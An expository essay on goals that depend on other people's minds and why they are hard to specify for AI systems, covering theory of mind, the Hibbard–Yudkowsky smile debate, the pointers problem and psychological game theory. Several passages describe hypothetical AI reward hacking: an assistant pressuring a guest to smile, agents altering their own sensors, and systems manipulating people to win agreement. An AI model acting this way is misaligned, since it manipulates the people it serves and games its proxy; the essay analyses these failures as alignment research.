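# Goals about other people's minds, and how an AI system could learn them

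## What does it mean for a goal to depend on someone else's mind?

A goal is about another mind if its fulfilment depends on what someone else feels, believes or wants. Such goals are ordinary. Suppose Ana is planning a birthday party for her friend Ben and wants him to enjoy it. She can choose the guests, the food and the music, and she can watch Ben's face all evening, but she cares about whether he is enjoying himself. If Ben is bored and smiles out of kindness to her, the party has failed by Ana's own standard, even if she never finds out. An AI system that helps Ana must therefore work towards Ben's enjoyment, which no camera or microphone records.

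Ana may never find out, and this distinguishes her goal from a wish for her own peace of mind. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Weijers, 2017) examines a case that philosophers often use to illustrate this difference. Two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, thriving firms and the respect of their community. Only one was right, though their lives felt the same to them. Most people who compare the two say they prefer the undeceived life. Weijers thinks the comparison is too structurally flawed to support conclusions about well-being. He may be right, but the point about Ana's goal doesn't depend on such conclusions. The deceived man wanted his wife to love him and she did not, so his goal was unmet whether or not his life went worse for him.

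### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to someone and to use them to explain and predict what that person does. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* (1978). They called the ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because an observer can use the states they infer to predict behaviour.

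Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her videotapes of a person trying to get bananas that were out of reach in one of four ways, then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed the solution. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff suggested that she attributed to the person a purpose and knowledge of how to achieve it, but they also considered other explanations. Sarah had reached for things all her life, and might have picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence. Or she might have put herself in the person's place and chosen what she would do there. Ana could take similar shortcuts with the party, by repeating whatever worked last year or by throwing the party she would like herself. Both often work, so success alone is weak evidence that she has thought about Ben.

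To avoid this difficulty, researchers needed a case in which a person acts on a false belief, so that the facts alone give the wrong prediction. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published such a test in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith adapted it into the now-famous version with two dolls, Sally and Anne, in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts. Most three-year-olds name the place where the object really is, and children begin to pass spoken versions of the test at around four.

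Sally's belief is about a marble, but people also hold second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what another person believes. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) illustrates them with a story about a brother and sister. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box and does not notice that Murat is watching through the window. Ayla therefore thinks Murat will look in the drawer, although he knows the chocolate is in the toy box. Children typically learn to answer questions about what Ayla thinks one to three years after they pass the simpler test.

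To find out how children who fail are reasoning, Arslan and colleagues used stories in which the object moves once more after both siblings have gone, so that each wrong answer would point to a different way of reasoning. Among 72 children aged five and six, only 17% of answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 29% gave the object's real location and 65% gave the place where the second character, Murat, would really look. The children who gave the more common wrong answer had followed Murat's belief but lost track of Ayla's mistaken idea of it. Adults have limits too. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps of such nesting make people uncomfortable.

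### Acting on other minds

Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue in *Planning with Theory of Mind* that people use theory of mind both to predict others and to plan how to change what they think and feel. In their running example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck that he believes is in the north car park, but it has moved to the south one. His friend Grace knows this and wants to make him happy.

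Grace could predict where Harold will go from a good record of his habits, since he always heads for the place where he last saw the truck. But to know what to do, she needs a causal model, one that represents which things bring about which others, and correlations do not supply it. Suppose Harold uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south car park. His choice of door then predicts his destination very well, but if he believes the truck is to the north, urging him through the south door achieves nothing, because he would walk out and turn north. Getting him to look out of the south window does work, because it changes the belief that is sending him the wrong way. Similarly, guests who enjoy themselves tend to stay late, but Ana would not make Ben enjoy the party by hiding his coat so that he stays.

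Ho and colleagues find this kind of planning throughout social life. Teachers choose examples that will lead a pupil to the right conclusion. People calm their friends and try to look competent in front of colleagues. If Harold asks Grace about a cuisine she dislikes, she may call it "not bad" to spare his feelings. Brain imaging is consistent with this, since regions active when people reason about a character's beliefs are also active when people choose words or deceptive clues with someone else's thoughts in mind.

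How often people plan this way is less clear. Grace might keep using a turn of phrase because Harold smiles at it, without thinking about his mind. Ho and colleagues accept that habits like this probably produce much of everyday social behaviour, and they expect deliberate planning mostly where the goal or the situation is new. They also leave open how an experimenter could tell whether a successful attempt to influence someone came from theory of mind or from habit.

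### Four kinds of goal

Ana's wish that Ben enjoy the party is a goal about a feeling, as is a father's wish that his daughter stop being frightened after a nightmare. Such goals can also be unkind. Ho and colleagues cite research on people who make others angry to spur them into action, and on people who inflict suffering as punishment.

Other goals concern beliefs. A manager wants a colleague to know that the deadline has moved. Often the belief is about the person who has the goal, as when a job candidate wants the interviewers to think her capable, or when Ana wants Ben to see that she went to this trouble for his sake. These goals also differ in whether the belief has to be true. The manager's goal requires a true belief, because the colleague can't know that the deadline has moved unless it has. But if Ana's party is a surprise, she needs Ben to believe something false until Saturday.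 Anyone who helps with such a goal has to know whether the belief must be true.

A person can also want someone else to get what they want. This is helping in its plainest sense, and it appears very early in life. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which infants of 12 to 18 months watched an adult write with a marker. The marker fell off the table without the adult seeing it. When the adult began to search, the infants pointed to the marker or fetched it, and ignored other objects.

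Getting what one wants is different from feeling pleased. A man in hospital who wants his garden watered gets what he wants if a neighbour waters it, even if nobody tells him. It is harder to know how to help when a want rests on a mistake. If Harold wants to walk north only because he wrongly believes his lunch is there, a friend who helps him go north isn't doing him any good. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx describes a harder case, in which a person smokes only because they falsely believe it does almost no harm. He leaves open whether a helper should serve the want this person has or the want they would have with better information.

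The last kind of goal is for an attitude to have the right cause. Ana would be dismayed to learn that Ben enjoyed himself because somebody had drugged the punch, or that he came only because he felt he owed her. Love is the classic example. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that in love we want from the other person neither a passion that is merely determined nor a freedom beyond our reach. d'Apollonia (1983) opens *Tristan cousu de fil blond*, an essay on the legendary couple Tristan and Iseult, who fall in love after drinking a potion, with this passage. Heikens-Berenpas (2011), in *Jean-Paul Sartre and the Possibility of Authentic Love*, interprets Sartre's later notebooks to mean that authentic love rules out tricking or forcing the other person into it.

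Nyholm (2024), in *More love troubles*, updates the potion example with two thought experiments. In one, you learn that your partner has always needed a drug to stay attached to you. In the other, you thought your partner was taking such a drug and learn that there never was one. Nyholm guesses, without survey evidence, that many people would find the first discovery disappointing and welcome the second. The philosopher Emma Gordon, whose book he is answering, thinks his argument against love drugs fails and is at most a reason for caution. They disagree partly about whether people value only the way a partner loves them, which a drug might leave intact, or also what causes the love. If the cause matters even to some people, those people could not tell whether they have what they want from a complete description of their partner's mind at one moment. They would also need to know how it came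 to be that way.

### Two roles for theory of mind

Suppose now that Ana asks an AI assistant to help with the party, and the assistant sees that she has booked a karaoke machine. It needs theory of mind to work out what Ana wants, as it would if she were building a shed. Once it understood what shed she wanted, it would only have to reason about physical materials. But her goal for the party includes Ben's enjoyment, so even if the assistant understood Ana perfectly, it would still need some representation of Ben's mind to tell a good plan from a bad one.

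Ana's beliefs about Ben involve both roles. Suppose Ana books karaoke because she believes Ben loves it, when in fact he dreads it. An assistant that ignores Ben will conclude that Ana likes karaoke. An assistant that knows Ben dreads it, and assumes Ana knows too, will conclude that she wants to embarrass him. Only an assistant that models what Ana believes about Ben can recognize that she is trying to please him and has reason to warn her that the plan is about to go wrong. The second assistant makes much the same error as most of the children who failed the test of Arslan and colleagues, because it substitutes what is really in one person's mind for what a second person believes is there. Inferring the beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible is called inverse planning.

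The nesting gets deeper when Ana's goal is about a belief. If she wants Ben to think that she likes his brother, the assistant has to represent what Ana wants Ben to believe about her feelings. Most research on machines has not gone this far. In their review of computational models of theory of mind, Langley and colleagues noted that even people struggle at these levels, and they covered only first-order models.

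### Utility, reward and world models

Researchers who want to build such an assistant can describe goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Ana's would rank a party that Ben enjoys above one that he endures, and having no party might fall somewhere between. Outcomes can include mental states, such as Ben's enjoyment, as well as physical events.

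De Font-Reaulx points out that the numbers in a utility function leave out the reasons for them. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. A utility function can assign high numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it cannot represent that she values the vaccine because it helps her avoid the flu. So if Ana's karaoke machine breaks down, an assistant that has learned only that she rates karaoke highly will look for another machine, while one that has also learned her reason can look for something else Ben might like. Knowing people's reasons also makes it possible to predict their preferences about things nobody has seen them choose. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger in another country would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens other things that people generally care about.

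To hold such reasons, a system needs a world model, which is an agent's internal representation of how the world is and how it changes. On de Font-Reaulx's account, the value a person places on an outcome is its worth in itself plus the value it gets from changing the chances of other things they value, as predicted by their world model. In Ana's world model, karaoke leads to Ben's enjoyment. Once she learns that it doesn't, the machine loses its value to her, though what she wants for Ben hasn't changed.

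In the assistant's world model, Ben's enjoyment would be a latent variable, a quantity that a system infers from observations and never observes directly. The assistant can observe that Ben laughed, left at half past ten and sent a warm message the next day. From these observations it estimates how much he enjoyed himself, and the estimate can be wrong.

A reward function is the rule that scores a learning system's behaviour during training. The score has to come from something the training process can compute, such as a rating or a sensor reading, whereas a utility function may rank outcomes by features that nobody can measure. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which is harmless for some purposes. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) treats them alike as long as both can depend on the whole history of events. Goals about causes need this condition, because a rule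 that scores only the partner's final state of mind gives the same result with or without the drug.

Value learning means getting an AI system to learn from evidence what people want, because even small errors in a hand-written goal can lead to bad results. In the ambitious version that Shah describes, the system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The goal is to do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah doubted that this was the right target, partly because the system would need a good account of the mistakes people make. Ana's karaoke booking is one of those mistakes, and it comes from what she believes about Ben rather than what she wants for him.

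## Why can such a goal not be written in terms of what can be observed?

The easiest way to give a machine a goal about happiness would be to reward it for signs of happiness. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed this in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He did not trust rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he thought a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into more capable machines as fixed emotional values, so that these machines learned to repeat whatever made people happy. Hibbard saw some of the risks, and warned that a machine whose only aim was to raise average happiness might learn to kill unhappy people.

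### Smiles and smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used this proposal as an example of failure in a book chapter he circulated in 2006. He asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular smileys if the recogniser counted a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that the scenario contradicts itself, because it needs a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face.

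Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone wants. A superintelligence would notice every difference between a molecular smiley and Ben's face, but it might still classify both as smiles, because nothing in a picture shows which category it belongs to. He illustrated this with an old, possibly untrue story about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and it then classified another 100 perfectly. In the army's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

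Yudkowsky supported the story by counting the ways a learner could classify images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Labelled photographs rule out only some of these divisions, and the learner's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preferences, determines which of the rest it chooses. Critics have since pointed out that such counts reveal little about real learners, whose biases favour many categories that people find sensible. Present language models do not mistake a smiley for a happy person, so on this point Hibbard's confidence has held up better than Yudkowsky's doubts.

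Yudkowsky's second argument applies even if the machine has exactly Hibbard's concept of a human smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A better recogniser would not prevent this, because the machine has correctly recognised these as human smiles.

### Scoring Ben's smiles

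The same thing can happen at Ana's party without any superintelligence. Suppose Ben smiles with probability 0.9 if he is happy and 0.6 if he is only being polite. Ana's assistant can arrange a good party, which makes him happy with probability 0.7, so he smiles with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. The assistant can instead pressure him, for example by telling him in front of everyone that Ana will be heartbroken if he looks glum. He then always smiles, but he is happy with probability only 0.2. A system scored on smiles chooses pressure because it raises the probability of a smile from 0.81 to 1.

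Making smiles a more reliable sign of happiness would not help. If Ben smiled at ordinary parties exactly when he was happy, the good party would produce smiles only 70% of the time, and pressure would beat it by a wider margin.

The assistant could instead be scored on the happiness it infers from Ben's smile, but this also fails if the inference ignores what caused the smile. At a good party, seeing Ben smile raises the probability that he is happy from 0.70 to 0.63 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.78. An assistant that uses this figure for smiles under pressure too will again prefer pressure. To choose the party, it needs a model in which pressure makes Ben smile without making him happy.

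| Plan | Ben smiles | Ben is happy | Happiness inferred, ignoring the cause of the smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good party | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Pressure to smile | 100% | 20% | 78% |

An assistant with the right model of Ben could use a score based only on what it sees and does. The score would be 0.78 for a smile at a good party, 0.37 for no smile at a good party, and 0.20 for a smile under pressure. The party then averages 0.81 × 0.78 + 0.19 × 0.37 = 0.70, and the assistant makes the same choice as it would if it scored Ben's happiness itself. So the goal can, in a sense, be written in observable terms as long as the model of Ben stays fixed. But the scores come from that model. If the assistant learns that Ben also smiles when he is embarrassed, the scores are wrong, and the assistant can't correct them from the list alone. It has to go back to the original goal, which is that Ben be happy.

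### Hibbard's later answer

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard himself proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the state of that model, rather than directly from observations. He was responding to Ring and Orseau, who had argued that an agent rewarded through its observations would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter those observations. Hibbard contrasted this with his feelings about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cared about the dogs, he had a reason to avoid anything that would make his beliefs about them less accurate.

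His formal example has three hidden true-or-false variables. The agent can see two of them, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own sensors. The variables follow a regular sequence, except that one flips unexpectedly 1% of the time. The agent expects to score less if it overwrites its sensors, because it would gradually lose track of the variables, so it leaves the sensors alone.

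This is an advance on rewarding smiles, but a limited one. Hibbard argued from examples and did not prove that agents of this kind never delude themselves. In the example, the agent's actions don't affect the hidden variables, whereas Ana's assistant is meant to affect Ben. Giving an agent an incentive to track a hidden variable also doesn't help if its designers picked the wrong one.

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, which makes it hard to pick out what the goal refers to in that model. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard contrasts this with a self-driving car, whose engineers write the model and can define the goal in its terms. When an agent learns its own model, the designer can only supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and rely on the agent to find what matches it. If nothing matches, the agent fails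 or keeps looking. Hibbard expected designers to manage this in the physical world, and he listed happiness alongside health and wealth as things they might describe.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that such matching is straightforward. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he asks what, if anything, the latent variables in a person's world model correspond to, either in the world or in another world model. He calls these variables pointers because they seem to the person to refer to real things.

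Wentworth starts from an idealised person who chooses the action a that maximises E[u(X) | do(a)]. X stands for all the variables in the person's world model, u is the utility function, and E is an average over the ways the person thinks things might be. The "do" means that the person brings the action about rather than merely observing it. Most of the variables in X are latent, even those for trees and cars, so the utility function takes things the person has inferred as its inputs.

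People care about the true values of these variables. The average E[u(X)] is only the person's estimate of how good things are. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a country that the pictures do not show, so he ranks it equal to the others. If the pictures sometimes include news reports of mass graves, and he ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that he wants killings kept out of the news.

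More pictures would not solve this, because things that look the same may differ inside in ways that matter. A smiling person, for example, may not be happy. The AI also cannot wait for the person who holds the goal to find out whether it has been met. Wentworth hopes that someone who disappeared ten years ago has lived happily since, though he may never know. He also cares about people he will never meet or even think about. His choices do not affect them, so his behaviour cannot reveal how much he cares.

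Finally, a person's goals may depend on variables that match nothing in the AI's model. Suppose someone wants ghosts to actually be happy, and would not be content with merely believing that they are. If the AI uses this person's world model, it will make the person's mistakes. If it uses its own, better model, which contains no ghosts, the utility function is missing one of its inputs.

Some readers of the essay thought the ghosts were no problem, because the person wants any ghosts there are to be happy, and if there are none, nothing needs doing. That seems right for someone who lights incense now and then. It is less satisfying for someone who explains honesty, hard work and loyalty to family as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts content. After learning that there are no ghosts, this person would presumably find other reasons for most of these things, but might not trust their own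 first reaction. An AI that merely predicted that reaction and acted on it could serve the person badly. The smoker whom de Font-Reaulx describes raises the same question about wants that rest on a mistake, but a helper can get more guidance from the smoker's other wants.

Another objection is that translating between the two models is the wrong aim. On this view, a person needs an AI whose estimates they have reason to trust, as patients already trust psychiatrists. A patient may think of depression as one hidden condition, while the psychiatrist thinks of it as a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. The patient can still believe that the psychiatrist is the better judge of how severe the depression is. Unlike a simple translation, this approach works when the parts of the two models do not match one to one. It also makes the person's own standards part of the answer. But Ana must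 still decide whether to trust the assistant about Ben's enjoyment, and she cannot check its estimates against the enjoyment itself.

### When the model changes

A related problem arises within a single agent when its model of the world changes. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that the agent's model contains. Suppose an agent trained on classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell which states meet the goal. An agent could avoid this by defining its goal entirely through its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents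 to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

His own method is to find a map from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The agent can then evaluate a new state by looking up the old state or states it corresponds to. A program searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

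In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four places. It then learns that there are five. The best map the program found in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and divided the middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The agent still headed for the right end, as it should. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it becomes impractical to compute for large models.

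The corridor is also an unusually easy case because the agent can see when it is at either end. Suppose Ana's assistant replaces a model in which Ben is either happy or not with one that tracks his excitement, relief, tiredness and sense of belonging. Some combinations of these should count as happy and others should not, but the assistant has no sensor that can tell it when Ben is in a happy one. If it uses his smile instead, it is again relying on something that can occur when he isn't happy.

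### Why Ben's happiness is harder to point to than a tree

Wentworth is fairly confident that at least some latent variables correspond to something in the world, and he gives trees as an example. Trees grow all over the Earth, and examining one helps us understand others, so even an alien with a very different world model could recognise the pattern. If Ana and her assistant disagree about whether something in the garden is a tree, they can walk round it or look at a slice of the trunk.

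Ben's enjoyment has regular causes and effects too, or nobody could infer it. But Ana cannot show anyone a sample of it. People who label photographs to teach a machine about happiness judge it from faces, so the labels contain their mistakes. A labeller fooled by a polite smile will record it as happiness, and collecting more data of the same kind will not remove the error.

Ben, unlike a tree being studied by a botanist, also knows that he is being watched. He may smile to spare Ana's feelings. The more she cares about his smile, the more reason he has to smile whatever he feels, so his smile is least reliable as a sign of his feelings when she most wants to see it.

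People also agree less about what the word refers to. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises work by Stark and Hoey, who found no consensus on what emotions are or which data count as evidence of them. Some theories combine physiological, affective and social signals, but computer scientists often track facial expressions, gait or heart rate and treat the result as emotion. Ana doesn't need to settle the theory, because she knows Ben and can ask what he likes, but an engineer who has to choose a variable for the reward function needs a more definite answer.

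### Defining happiness as a brain state

*Happiness maximizer*, an outline by Yudkowsky and others, lists the replacements people tend to suggest once smiles have failed as a target: pleasure, then happiness, then "true happiness", and finally "do what I mean". Pleasure, at least, sounds like something a brain scanner could detect. One could define Ben's happiness as a pattern of activity in his brain, which he presumably could not fake as he could a polite smile.

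To find the right pattern, though, researchers would have to compare brain scans with other evidence of happiness, usually what people say and do. If many of the volunteers who reported enjoying themselves were just being polite, the pattern would partly reflect politeness.

The system would also aim for the pattern itself. Hibbard's 2011 paper describes an experiment in which rats went without food to keep stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. A system scored on Ben's brain activity might do something similar to Ben. A definition abstract enough to fit any kind of mind has a different weakness. Yudkowsky imagines a system satisfying it with a tiny agent whose "happiness counter" stands at a googolplex.

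There may not be a single pattern to find. Kent Berridge has argued that wanting something and liking it depend on distinct processes in the brain, so a person can crave what gives them little pleasure. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly that an organism's sense of good and bad comes from many mechanisms, which evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. It concludes that no mathematically defined utility function can capture them. That conclusion is too strong for Ana's purposes, because she needs only an estimate of how much one friend enjoyed one evening, and a system may be able to learn something that nobody could write down. But the argument is a reason to doubt that one reading on one scanner would be enough.

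Some goals about other minds also depend on more than the present state of a brain. A scan of the manager's colleague could not show whether the deadline has moved, and a scan of someone in love might not show whether the love began with a potion.

### Asking Ben

The assistant could also ask Ben whether he enjoyed himself. His answer may well be better evidence than his smile, especially if he knows that Ana will never hear it. But the same kindness that made him smile may lead him to say he had a lovely time. He may also misjudge his own feelings. Wentworth allows that people have some introspective access to their own world models but does not assume that this access is complete or reliable. Nobody can ask the strangers whose happiness Wentworth cares about.

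In a 2004 proposal, which Yudkowsky quoted in the email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard came to rely on people's agreement. One set of learning processes would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. A second set would learn how to act, and its reward would be the happiness that the first set recognised. The machine would keep updating its model of happiness as the world changed.

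Yudkowsky thought that this did not solve the problem. Instead of smileys, he now imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" On 15 June 2006, Hibbard replied, withdrawing the idea of hard-wired recognition but defending learning from agreement. He wrote that people broadly agree about what counts as a human being, and that a machine rewarded for classifying things as they do would learn to share that consensus.

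Hibbard was probably right that a capable machine could learn the consensus. But a machine rewarded for agreement has an incentive to get people to agree, even by manipulating them, and this need not improve its judgements about happiness. An assistant should instead treat Ben's answer as evidence about his happiness, and consider who asked him and why he might have said it. An assistant that does this already has his happiness in its model as a variable separate from his answer.

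### Relying on a concept that any good learner would find

Perhaps nobody needs to define happiness, because a capable system will form the concept by itself. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different kinds of learners arrive at many of the same concepts, because those concepts are useful for predicting the world. Wentworth's example is an alien that recognises trees. In *The Pragmascope Idea*, he proposes looking for evidence by training two neural networks with different architectures on the same data and trying to translate one network's concepts into the other's.

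Happiness is a plausible concept for an AI system to learn because it helps with prediction. If the assistant knows that Ben is happy, it can predict that he will stay longer, talk more and come again next year. A learner without this concept would have to discover each of these connections separately.

Most of the work on the hypothesis has used easier examples. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticizes Wentworth and his collaborator David for repeatedly using dogs, trees and volumes of gas, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness, although arguments about human values are often about such concepts. The essay proposes a standard set of examples for testing the mathematics, from balls and oranges through a particular dog to monogamy and consciousness. It is a plan for future work and reports no results. But it shows how much of the case for shared concepts rests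 on physical objects and animals, and how little anyone has yet worked out for the concepts that Ana's goal needs.

Comments on the essay suggest why the harder end of the list may turn out differently. One reader doubts that "chair" is a natural abstraction. Stools and aeroplane seats are alike in that one person can sit on them, so an agent that never sat down might have no use for the category. Another reader notes that people who put out ant traps deceive the ants, but few would call them dishonest, perhaps because people do not regard ants as partners in communication. The reader worries that a superintelligence might see people the same way. A third points out that words such as "honesty" imply approval, so deciding whether something is honest partly means deciding whether it is good.

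Happiness could be a natural pattern in Wentworth's sense, one that helps predict Ben's behaviour, while its boundaries still depend on what people value. Whether drugged contentment counts as the happiness Ana wants for Ben depends partly on her values, and a concept learned for prediction may not settle it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was disputed for years. He argues that a machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether ending her life support was murder, because the Greeks never had to face the question.

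Even a shared concept would not be enough to give a machine the goal. An alien might talk with Ana until both were sure they meant the same thing by happiness, and still not care whether Ben was happy. To give a learning system the goal, a designer has to find the right variable among a great many unlabelled ones and connect the reward to it. This task is called grounding. The system is likely to have a closely related variable for how happy Ben looks to Ana. If the designer connects the reward to that one by mistake, the assistant may pressure Ben to smile even though it understands what happiness is.

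## How have economists and logicians written down goals about other minds?

Economists and logicians have mostly set the grounding problem aside. They start from a description that already gives a value to Ben's happiness or beliefs, then work out what follows from a goal defined on that value. Economists have let one person's utility depend on another person's utility or on people's beliefs. Logicians write the goal as a formula that is either true or false.

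### Caring about another person's utility

Suppose Ana's total utility from an evening is her private utility, meaning what she gets from the evening herself, plus half of Ben's total utility, and Ben's total is defined the same way. Each total depends on the other, so neither can be computed first. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) studied when such a system still gives everyone a definite utility.

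The simplest version is U = u + AU. Here u lists the private utilities, U lists the totals, and A is a table of the weights that people put on one another. Solving for U gives U = (I − A)^−1 u, where I is the identity matrix. If Ana's private utility is 2 and Ben's is 4, the equations are:

U_Ana = 2 + 0.5 × U_Ben

U_Ben = 4 + 0.5 × U_Ana

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U_Ana = 4 + 0.25 × U_Ana. Ana's total is therefore 4 ÷ 0.75, or about 5.33, and Ben's is about 6.67.

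Adding up the feelings in rounds gives the same result. Ana and Ben start with 2 and 4. In each round, we add half of the other person's previous total to each starting number, which gives 4 and 5, then 4.5 and 6, then 5 and 6.25. Ana's pleasure at Ben's pleasure at her own good evening counts for only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of her original pleasure, so the additions shrink and the totals converge.

If both weights were 1, the additions would never shrink. Ana's equation would become U_Ana = 6 + U_Ana, which no number satisfies. With two people, the product of the weights must be below 1, so Ana can put a weight of 1.5 on Ben's utility as long as his weight on hers is below two thirds. As the product approaches 1, the totals become very large. With weights of 0.9, the same evening is worth about 29.5 to Ana and 30.5 to Ben. If the product is above 1, the equations still have a solution, but it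 makes no sense. For example, if Ana's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, her total is −10 and his is −6, although both enjoyed themselves and wish each other well.

In larger groups, the sum can grow without end even when every pair is well within the limit. This happens if five friends each put a weight of 0.3 on each of the other four. The product for any pair is only 0.09, but each person's weights add up to 1.2. Bergstrom used dominant-diagonal matrices to analyse well-behaved systems. In the linear case, the sum stays finite if each person's weights on the others add up to less than 1.

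Other systems have more than one solution. In an example from *Games of Love and Hate*, by the economists Ray and Vohra, each person's utility is the square root of the other's, so both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1. The equations do not determine whether two people who love each other are both happy or both unhappy.

When there is a single solution, Ana's choices depend on a weighted sum of her own private enjoyment and Ben's. In the example, her total equals (u_Ana + 0.5 × u_Ben) ÷ 0.75, so she will give up one unit of her own enjoyment whenever Ben gains more than two. She would make the same choices if she ignored Ben's feelings about her and simply gave his private enjoyment a weight of 0.5. Anyone estimating such weights from her behaviour therefore couldn't tell which kind of concern she had.

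The formula also assumes that Ana's and Ben's utilities have fixed units, and a weight of 0.5 means nothing until those units are chosen. If Ben's numbers all doubled, Ana's weight on him would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and his weight on her would have to rise from 0.5 to 1. The product of the weights would stay at 0.25, so the choice of units doesn't affect whether the system breaks down. The formula also leaves out beliefs, so it can express Ana's wish that Ben enjoy his party but not her wish that it surprise him.

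### Letting utility depend on beliefs

John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti founded psychological game theory in 1989 with an example about surprise. One person can send another flowers or chocolates. The recipient likes both, but the sender enjoys surprising him, so if she thinks he expects flowers, she sends chocolates. If he can follow her reasoning, he will expect chocolates, and she should switch back. The only stable arrangement is for her to choose each gift with equal probability.

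In an ordinary game with one decision-maker and a finite number of options, the decision-maker can always settle on an option with the highest utility. No pair of utilities for flowers and chocolates can therefore reproduce this example. Modeling the sender requires a belief-dependent utility function, which takes both outcomes and people's beliefs as inputs.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, survey the motives that economists have described this way. The one that researchers have tested most is guilt. In its simple form, a person loses utility by leaving someone with less than they expected:

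Ben's utility = Ben's money − θ × max(0, what Ana expected − what Ana gets)

The weight θ measures how much Ben minds letting Ana down. Suppose θ is 1 and Ana has trusted Ben with money. He can keep 14 and leave her 0, or share so that each gets 10. If Ana expects 8, keeping the money is worth 14 − 8 = 6 to him and sharing is worth 10, so he shares. If she expects 2, keeping the money is worth 14 − 2 = 12, so he keeps it. The money on offer is the same in both cases, and under interdependent utility her expectation would have made no difference.

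Since Ben can't see what Ana expects, he has to use his second-order belief. If he thinks 8 and 2 are equally likely, keeping is worth 9 on average, so he shares. He can also infer what she expects from what she has done. If Ana could have taken a safe 5 instead of trusting him, and she cares only about money, then she must expect at least 5. Once Ben realises this, any guilt weight above 0.8 is enough to make him share. Promising to share can also increase the guilt he would feel about keeping the money, because Ana expects more if she believes him.

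The formula counts every expectation, however unreasonable. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that a taxi driver who expected a passenger's entire wallet would probably annoy her rather than make her feel guilty. People can also avoid guilt by keeping other people's expectations low. In an example from Nielsen and Sebald, Ann has an exam on the morning after Bob's birthday party. She could take it two weeks later, but Bob doesn't know that. She has a reason not to tell him, because as long as he doesn't find out, he won't expect her at the party and she can stay away without guilt. Ann can therefore achieve her goal of not disappointing Bob without doing anything to make him happy.

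### Reciprocity and image

Reciprocity is the wish to be kind to people who are kind and unkind to people who are not. Kindness also depends on beliefs. In the standard definition, Ana's kindness to Ben is the payoff she thinks she is giving him, minus the midpoint between the lowest and highest payoffs she thinks she could have given him. Ben's utility is his money plus θ × (his kindness to Ana) × (her kindness to him). The product is positive when both are kind or both are unkind.

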